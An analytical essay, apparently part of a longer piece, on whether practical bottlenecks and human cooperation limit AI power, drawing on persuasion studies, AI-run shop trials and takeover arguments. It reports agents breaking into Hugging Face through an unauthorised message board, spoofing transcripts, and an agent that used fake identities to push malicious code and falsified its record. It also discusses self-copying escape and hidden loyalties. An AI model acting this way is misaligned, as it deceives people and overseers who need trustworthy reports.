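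The commenter who criticised Heninger lists comparable plans for pinball. Somebody who only wanted a high score could open the back of the machine, replace its chips or fake a photograph of the display. More generally, a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes intelligence as acting on the world to narrow down what can happen, rather than passively forecasting it. For an AI, such a plan might be to copy itself onto computers in many countries before anybody was looking for it, so that it would matter little which official noticed first.

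Plans that rely less on people tend to rely more on physical means, such as the sluices, dykes and low-lying land that the Dutch had. In the pinball discussion, one commenter notes that people designed a vaccine in two days, and would not risk the planet on the assumption that no intelligence could design a deadly virus. Another replies that computation alone would not be enough, because the designer would first have to run many laboratory experiments.

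## Work that better thinking cannot speed up

Moderna had settled on a design for its Covid-19 vaccine by 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Nearly all of the eleven months in between went into manufacturing doses, injecting volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill. A far cleverer designer might have produced a better vaccine, but could have saved at most two days on the design.

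The argument from bottlenecks is a generalisation from cases like this. Its premise is that intelligence is one input among several, so once there is plenty of it, the supply of the other inputs determines how much gets done. People who make this argument can accept that intelligence is general and very useful, and only deny that its usefulness keeps growing.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that several processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to thinking. Suppose a project takes a year, a share x of that time goes on work that thinking cannot speed up, and better thinking makes the rest s times faster. The project then takes x + (1 − x)/s years, so it speeds up by a factor of:

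1/(x + (1 − x)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/x. If x is 0.3, thinking ten times faster speeds up the project 2.7 times, thinking a hundred times faster speeds it up about 3.26 times, and infinitely fast thinking would speed it up 3.33 times. Some people write the limit as 1/(1 − x), which is right only if x is the share that thinking *can* speed up.

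Economists use a more flexible version, because one input can sometimes partly replace another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do so. At zero, inputs work like left and right shoes, and an extra left shoe is worth nothing. At 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, so the shortage doesn't limit how far output can grow.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives the limit as (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) when the elasticity σ is below 1 and the other inputs stay fixed. Here θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when there is 1 percent more of the automated work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that can also move its budget towards the tasks that slow it down. The table applies both models to a case in which machines do 70 percent of the work,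 start out as cost-effective as people, and then become infinitely good at that work.

| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up, other inputs fixed | Greatest speed-up, budget can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

Amdahl's figure of 3.3 appears at the top right because time saved on one step of a project can be used for the next. The other figures vary so much that knowing only that there is a bottleneck is not very informative. Jones also shows that a 1 percent improvement in machine intelligence speeds up research by 1 percent multiplied by machines' share of spending, so a 40 percent share gives a 0.4 percent speedup. As machines improve, the laboratory can spend less on them, so their share falls and each further improvement helps less.

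Moving money to the slow steps greatly sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. The American government paid for production before anyone knew whether the Covid-19 vaccines worked, and regulators prepared to examine the results quickly. Money could not make trial volunteers catch the virus sooner, but a surge in infections that autumn shortened the wait for results.

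### What the other inputs are

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama applies the argument to economic growth, in response to people who expect superintelligence to raise growth in rich countries from 2 or 3 percent a year to 10 percent or more. He says humans together already have more cognitive ability than ever before, so a lack of it isn't holding back growth. The constraints he names are natural resources, the trial and error that any new physical product needs, and politics.

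Fukuyama's best example is drinking water. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that advanced AI would soon supply it to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everybody knows what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for one, workers fear for their jobs, shopkeepers don't want the street dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. Armed gangs in some cities resell water at extortionate prices and will attack anyone who threatens the business. He thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

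That last step is too strong, because people have occasionally overcome the obstacle. In 1993 the water authority in Phnom Penh, Cambodia, was losing about 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, removed corrupt staff, installed meters and made powerful households pay, although by his account an army general once threatened him with a gun. By 2008 losses had fallen to about 6 percent. These changes needed no new engineering ideas, so Fukuyama is right about what was missing. But they took political skill, which is at least partly a mental ability, as well as foreign money, government support and fifteen years.

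Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects much more from AI but starts from the same point. In an essay of October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that people think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of the essay, lists the five limiting factors he identifies:

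- Experiments take time in the real world.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex, which includes the unpredictable ones.
- People may resist, or the work may need their consent.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects these factors to greatly limit what intelligence can achieve at first. He expects the limits to weaken over time as intelligence provides ways around them, but never to disappear completely. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build instruments that collect the missing data.

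His forecast for biology depends on this. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a speed-up of about ten times. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if better thinking can speed up at least nine-tenths of the work. Clinical trials alone often take several years, so he must be assuming that AI will also shorten the slow steps.

Noahpinion quotes François Chollet, who suggests a different reason for diminishing returns. He thinks there may be a best possible way of turning information into skill, so that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, which matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, and that people have not reached this limit, though nobody knows how close they are to it.

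### Evidence from software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI already writes a lot of code and computers record each step. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits. They then usually submit a pull request, asking colleagues to review a set of changes before it goes into the product. From time to time they package the product as a release for others to use.

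Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for adopters of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

| Measure | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
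|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the work AI produces and the human effort needed to turn it into something finished. New apps also became more common in three of four marketplaces, most sharply in Apple's and Chrome's, but their total share of users' attention did not grow. The data don't show whether many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

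This is fairly good evidence that human effort limits what AI coding tools achieve, but weaker evidence about institutions. Many people on GitHub work on their own projects, so the slow step may be one person's testing or indecision. The release figure also covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, because the method doesn't work for the rest. For one tool, that was 7,335 out of about 57,000. The estimates cover about 30 weeks after adoption, and some releases might take longer. The data also mostly exclude large companies' private software, where institutional rules matter most.

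*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their number of completed pull requests within a year. The records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend that may have had other causes, so the main estimate of AI's own effect is smaller, at 1.46 times. The gain was 44 percent in newer collections of code but only 12 percent in those from before 2022, and the 12 percent gain could be due to chance.

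Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company dealt with this mainly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

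In Amdahl's terms, the company reduced x by doing less of the slow work. Whether that was wise depends on what the human reviewers used to catch. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but this measure would miss faults that take a year to cause trouble. He and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because the company wanted the change and had set no limit on spending for AI tools. A hospital or ministry whose checks are legally required could not drop them so easily, and we cannot infer from one willing firm how long a reluctant institution would resist.

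Public AI research code shows signs of the same thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, while the rate for those with a trace was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. Among the heaviest automators, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so they were already less inclined to wait for a reviewer.

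### Whether better thinking needs less data

Amdahl's law treats the amount of slow work as fixed. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) challenges that assumption. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After about seven weeks they stop, and scientists spend ten years studying the resulting 4 million bits. They work out that the pattern is probably a picture of a world with five dimensions, and two more pictures let them infer much of that world's physics. The senders are aliens who turn out to be slow and rather stupid. Humans trick them into giving access to their internet, then build tiny machines in the aliens' world. All this takes half a billion human years but only three of the aliens' days.

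Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. There is a theoretical limit to how much can be learned from data, because one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But 20 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one possibility out of a million, and a single photograph contains millions of bits.

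If he is right, better thinking also reduces the number of experiments. If it cuts the slow work to a tenth, x falls from 0.3 to 0.03, and the greatest possible speed-up rises from 3.3 to 33 times.

The bits have to be relevant to the question. titotal has written a critique of the apple claim, and a rough calculation shows one problem with the claim. By the third frame of an ordinary webcam video, an apple that started from rest has fallen about 2 centimetres. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, so the two theories disagree about the apple's position by less than the width of an atom, which is too small a difference for the webcam to record. Yudkowsky says only that the machine would consider relativity, perhaps ranking it below Newton's theory, and that is more plausible. To choose between the theories, the machine would need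 an observation for which their predictions differ measurably, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit.

Even in the story, the scientists have to make a major change to their theory when the third picture doesn't fit it, though the first two did. Near the end they read the aliens' physics papers and send instructions to the aliens' laboratories. They still need experiments, but they learn much more from those that others have done, and persuade others to do the rest.

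AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of the first. It can replace months of laboratory work on a new protein, which counts against Fukuyama's claim that no intelligence could simulate material objects well enough. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over five decades.

Better thinking can probably reduce the amount of data a study needs more easily than the time it takes. Suppose a disease kills 10 percent of patients within a year. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each of two groups to show that a drug cuts this to 8 percent. If a better understanding of the disease led to a drug that cut deaths to 5 percent, the trial would need only about 430 in each group. Either trial would still have to follow its patients for a year to count the deaths.

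### Delay and prevention

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a project can go, but doesn't stop it from finishing. If 30% of the work can't be sped up, a project that would have taken 30 years still takes at least 9. This limit is a serious objection to forecasts of explosive growth, and it might give governments time to react. It is a much weaker objection to the argument that greater intelligence brings power. An AI system whose projects all ran three times as fast as its rivals' would soon be far ahead of them, unless they had similar systems.

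Amodei accepts that the bottlenecks exist and that AI is dangerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and says this is the level that raises concerns for civilisation.

An AI could also gain power without speeding anything up, by taking control of things that already exist. The gangs in Fukuyama's example are powerful because they control a bottleneck, not because they know more about water than the city's engineers. When a company hands its reviews to AI tools, it puts those tools in a similar position, although nothing suggests that the tools in He and colleagues' study misused that position.

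Some bottlenecks could prevent an AI from gaining power, rather than just delay it, because someone refuses to carry out a necessary step. Amdahl's law assumes that every slow step eventually gets done, but a finance minister who won't pay for a project's pipes can stop it entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such limits when they say that an AI could not remove its constraints by improving its own design. The limit disappears if the minister changes his mind or if someone can persuade, bribe or replace him.

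## How AI systems fare against people and organisations today

Researchers have measured how well AI systems change people's minds, though mostly in typed conversations with members of the public rather than with decision-makers such as ministers. They have also studied people's attempts to persuade AI systems to give up their goods. In the summer of 2026, several AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one) attacked outside organisations during tests.

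### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled people who had a financial incentive to win. Their experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

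| Who argued | Number | Preparation | Gain in agreement, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the proposals | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
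| AI models | 6 | An instruction to argue with facts | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and could win £1,000 for performing best. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points, a larger margin than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over people picked at random. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, none was above the AI average.

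The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

The gap closed when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted models produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the models tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across all the groups, human and machine.

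The models won largely by making more claims, and do not seem to have found arguments that no human could match. This fits the limits argument, since it suggests that their advantage came from speed and quantity, which is closer to brute force than to better planning. But a machine trying to win would have no reason to slow down, and even the slowed models did as well as some of the world's best debaters.

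Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were very bad at spotting them. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

The last experiment involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023 increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, increased it by 21.3 pence. Canvassers usually meet people in person, so they may have been less persuasive when typing.

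Nobody argued the other side in any of these conversations. A minister hears from rivals, civil servants and old friends, and probably has more than a pound at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they were persuading, and that an AI's advantage might not hold against someone the listener already trusts.

### What makes a model more persuasive

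The power argument depends on how persuasive machines become as they improve, which a comparison with today's debaters can't show. An earlier and much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues.

Larger models were generally more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for a model's main training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The average effect was 9.4 points, so doubling it through more computing alone would take nearly six tenfold increases, or about 800,000 times as much computing. The returns diminish steeply, although computing is not the same as intelligence. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size did not reliably predict persuasion.

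The further training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second program to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and had the model send that one. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. People with modest equipment could therefore build a persuasive system without waiting for a more intelligent one.

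Giving the models information about each participant, such as age, politics and reasons for holding a view, increased their persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. This is some evidence against the common worry that a machine will study each person and find the argument that works on them, but the models had very little information about anyone compared with what a system could get from years of somebody's messages. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6.

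Instructing models to use information also made some of them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right with that instruction, and 78 percent otherwise. False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up persuaded people no more than one told to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a developer who combined the most effective choices in 2025 could have shifted opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing.

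### From one person to an electorate

A gain of 13 points means that somebody who rated a proposal at 45 might now rate it at 58, not that 13 percent of people changed their votes. Much of the gain also fades. In the 2025 project, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed the people who had argued with debaters, canvassers and AI models, mostly about ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered again, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the canvassers nor the AI still had a detectable effect on donations.

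If a campaign got one voter in ten to have a single conversation like these, average agreement across the electorate would be about 1.3 points higher at first and about 0.2 points higher ten months later. Reaching one in ten is optimistic, because the researchers paid their participants around £12 an hour, and most voters would rather not spend a quarter of an hour discussing planning policy with a machine.

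People's choice of candidate is also harder to change than their opinion about a policy. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. AI conversations may do somewhat better. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature in 2025 that, before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. But if both parties use such models, much of the effect may cancel out.

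The limits argument is therefore stronger for electorates than for individuals. There are two reasons for caution. First, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so a company that biased its own chatbot would not have to pay anybody to listen. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading. Second, an AI system might not need to persuade an electorate. A decision about a contract or a password may depend on one official, who could act the same day, so a change in belief that lasts ten months would be more than enough.

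### Shops run by AI

In 2025 Anthropic tested the opposite situation, in which a model had to protect something that people wanted. With the startup Andon Labs, it put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, an office messaging service.

Claudius lost money running the shop. Employees quickly talked it into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When another pointed out that a 25 percent staff discount made little sense when 99 percent of customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but went back to offering them within days.

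Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. The company also added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Cash may not have caused these improvements. It approved Claudius's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it handed out more refunds and store credit than before. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots and Cash added little independent judgement.

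One of the changes that helped the shop most was Anthropic's requirement that Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic concluded that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". The rule helped the shop more than adding another AI of the same kind did.

Employees could still manipulate Claudius. One told it that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and it accepted this without proof. It then treated the vote on a name as an election for the job, and announced that a member of staff had won.

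Late in 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try Claudius, an AI that ran a vending machine. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, Claudius stuck to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it dropped every price to zero. By the time it had also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and given it away, it was more than $1,000 in debt.

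The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, held out better at first. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet past produced forged board papers saying that Cash's authority and all profit-making sales were suspended. After discussing the papers with Claudius, Cash accepted them, and everything was free again.

The newsroom experiment is the most vivid evidence for the limits argument, because a capable system lost to persistent people who outnumbered it. The journalists could try dozens of approaches, and only one had to work. But several of the causes look temporary. Anthropic blames many of the failures on training that makes its models eager to help, which led Claudius to behave more like a kind friend than a shopkeeper. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that Claudius lost track of its instructions because the long conversations had filled up the text it could consider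 at once. The version in the newsroom also had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic sells. A system trained to guard its goals might be much harder to wear down, and a hostile AI might well guard its goals.

People fall for forged papers too. Danish tax clerks paid Sanjay Shah's claimants because the documents looked right, not because they wanted to be nice.

### Whether newer systems resist better

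Andon Labs ran a similar test in 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an AI agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor used another AI system to forge a letter on the hotel's letterhead saying that a request had official approval, but Vendo rejected that too. It also refused to shut itself down and hand control to a human, which is reassuring only if the person asking had no authority over it.

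Vendo did better against forgery than Cash, but the two tests were not equally hard. Even the first Claudius had refused orders for sensitive items, though it gave in on prices and free snacks, where pleasing the customer did no obvious harm. The article does not name the model behind Vendo, so the improvement could come from a better model, better instructions or easier questions. A fair comparison would give both systems the same forged documents.

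Even without being deceived, Vendo had trouble when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. The night before the conference it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, says its agents do very well with one task but get overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. He also says humans could hardly run the original vending machine any better now, but he is describing his own company's work.

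Andon Labs has since given AI agents larger businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna chooses the stock and prices at a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's account that the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

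These failures came from a lack of practical knowledge, and nobody had tricked either agent. They suggest how much an AI manager can depend on employees to tell it what a kitchen contains. Still, the employees mostly did what the agents asked. Mona's café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities, and Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The agents didn't have to outwit anyone to do this, because a company had given them authority and a budget.

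### Attacks on outside organisations

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how they worked together over several days through an unauthorised message board. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organisation to work inside OpenAI for six days. According to METR's figures, as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

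Hobbes thought that a multitude could not act together without somebody to enforce agreement. Here several hundred agents acted together for a few days with no human leader, which counts against the assumption that humans will always have the advantage of numbers. However, OpenAI had supplied the computers, so the agents did not have to take them from anyone to reach those numbers. According to METR, the agents were apparently trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked, not to gain power.

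The attack was mainly on computers, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can get its way with people. DHInsights draws the same distinction, and mentions that a model made by Meta breached an outside company during a test. METR's investigation found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so people who oversee AI cannot simply trust an agent's own record of what it did.

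In a different incident that month, an agent did try to manipulate a person. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It used invented online identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who approve changes, to accept the code. The maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and refused.

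DHInsights reports that the agent then falsified the record. The institute had not expected behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American. But all the attempts failed, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the institute as saying it knows of no real-world harm. The models also had fewer restrictions than the ones the public uses, because the institute had turned off their safety filters (Willison, 2026).

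The maintainer's refusal is direct evidence for the limits argument. The agent had the technical skill to write the code and enough social understanding to invent supporters for it, but it could not get the code accepted without one person's approval. However, this kind of check depends on how well people carry it out, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already letting more of its code through without human review.

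One refusal is also weak evidence of how often other people would refuse. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, because maintainers warn one another, but an AI system can make many of them with little effort.

Humans have already succeeded with the same tactic by being more patient. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to XZ Utils, a file-compression program found on many Linux computers. Other accounts, probably fake, complained to its overworked maintainer that he was too slow and should share control. He gave Jia Tan shared control, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden way into computers that used the program. A Microsoft engineer discovered it that March, before it had spread widely, while investigating why his logins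 were taking half a second longer than usual.

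## Influence gained by working inside institutions

Jia Tan got control of XZ Utils mostly by doing useful work on it for two years. An AI system might gain influence over a company or government in much the same way, even without a secret plan. If it did its work well, people might keep giving it more to do until they could hardly manage without it. Armies, friction and uncooperative officials mostly obstruct outsiders, so they hinder a system less when the institution itself has put it to work.

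### Automated firms

Patel expects firms run by AI to outcompete the rest by ordinary commercial means. His earlier essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, explains how, though he is only 25 percent sure that it is roughly right. He assumes AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. A firm with one excellent AI engineer could then have thousands of them for the price of the computing power, and could copy whole teams that work well together. Google's chief executive cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of one AI manager could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and pass on what they learned to a central model. Such a firm might outcompete Google even if no copy was more intelligent than the manager it replaced.

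The essay doesn't predict that one firm will take over the economy. Easy internal communication lets a firm grow, but its plans can stop matching what customers want, and it needs profits and losses to correct them. The essay also expects a worse conflict between managers and owners, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing.

The reader who answered Patel by imagining thousands of copies of one AI system working towards the same ends also argued that human groups have to combine people with different abilities, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct them. Every copy of the AI, however, could have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social sense.

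Copies of a model share abilities but not necessarily aims. Two copies could represent opposite sides in a lawsuit, each trying to win. They would work together against their clients only if both cared more about some common outcome than about their own assignments. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate for a few days. One disadvantage of being alike is that the same deception can fool both agents, as when Claudius and its AI boss accepted the same forged board papers.

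### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes and obedience.
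2. AI systems that do the same work better or more cheaply reduce that need. Firms and countries that refuse to use them fall behind those that do.
3. People then have less to withhold, so their deliberate influence weakens too.
4. Institutions increasingly pursue whatever else rewards them, such as profit or their own survival.
5. The damage spreads, because a company that no longer needs workers can spend its money on changing laws and public opinion.
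6. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to secure food and land.

The 1981 strike by American air traffic controllers illustrates the third step. More than 11,000 walked out, and President Reagan dismissed them. Their work was essential, but supervisors and military controllers could do enough of it to keep many flights running.

In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think businesses reliably serve ordinary people because those people can sell their work and so have money to spend. Governments also depend on people, because they tax workers' incomes and because even a totalitarian state needs human police, who might refuse an order or let someone else overthrow the government.

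Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI and sharing them out, would make citizens depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them for revenue. They also warn that the process might look like prosperity. In their simplified model, wages rise at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

Their best real-world evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. In Kuwait, which gets most of its revenue from oil, the emir suspended parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo traced countries' records back as far as 1800 and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not made governments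 more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross answered in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. The evidence gives the mechanism some support, but suggests that strong institutions can resist it if they exist before the money arrives.

Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most rich democracies. However, their influence depends on officials and soldiers who respect election results, and Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to take over those jobs as well.

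*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while machines still needed people for a tenth of the work, those people could withhold their labor. They might even have more bargaining power than workers do now, because their work would be a bottleneck.

### Rulers who need fewer people

In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster version of the problem, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag members out. The soldiers did not, and 190 members voted to end martial law, which was lifted within about six hours of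 being declared.

If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of going along with it, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000. If machines reduce the number needed to 20, the chance rises to 82 percent. Real plots can survive a few refusals, and soldiers decide partly by watching each other, so these figures only illustrate why the number of people matters.

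Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make such cooperation unnecessary. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. An insider at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into computers.

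This argument and the one about gradual disempowerment both accept the central premise of the limits argument, that power depends on cooperation, as Hobbes and Hume also thought. But if rulers need cooperation only because they need people to do things, machines that can do those things remove the protection this need gives people. The machines would only have to be competent, obedient and numerous, which is a much lower standard than superintelligence.

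The two arguments differ about who ends up with the power. In a coup, a person holds it at first. But a dictator with an army of machines would depend entirely on their continued obedience, like Hume's sultan with his mamluks. If the machines had goals of their own, he would have armed them and removed the people who could have stopped them.

AI could also make coups harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to require military systems to obey the law, and to have independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders would be a better safeguard than a conscript who might obey them out of fear. But officials would have to insist on this before buying the machines, while a ruler still needed the officials' consent.

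### Authority, ownership and the off switch

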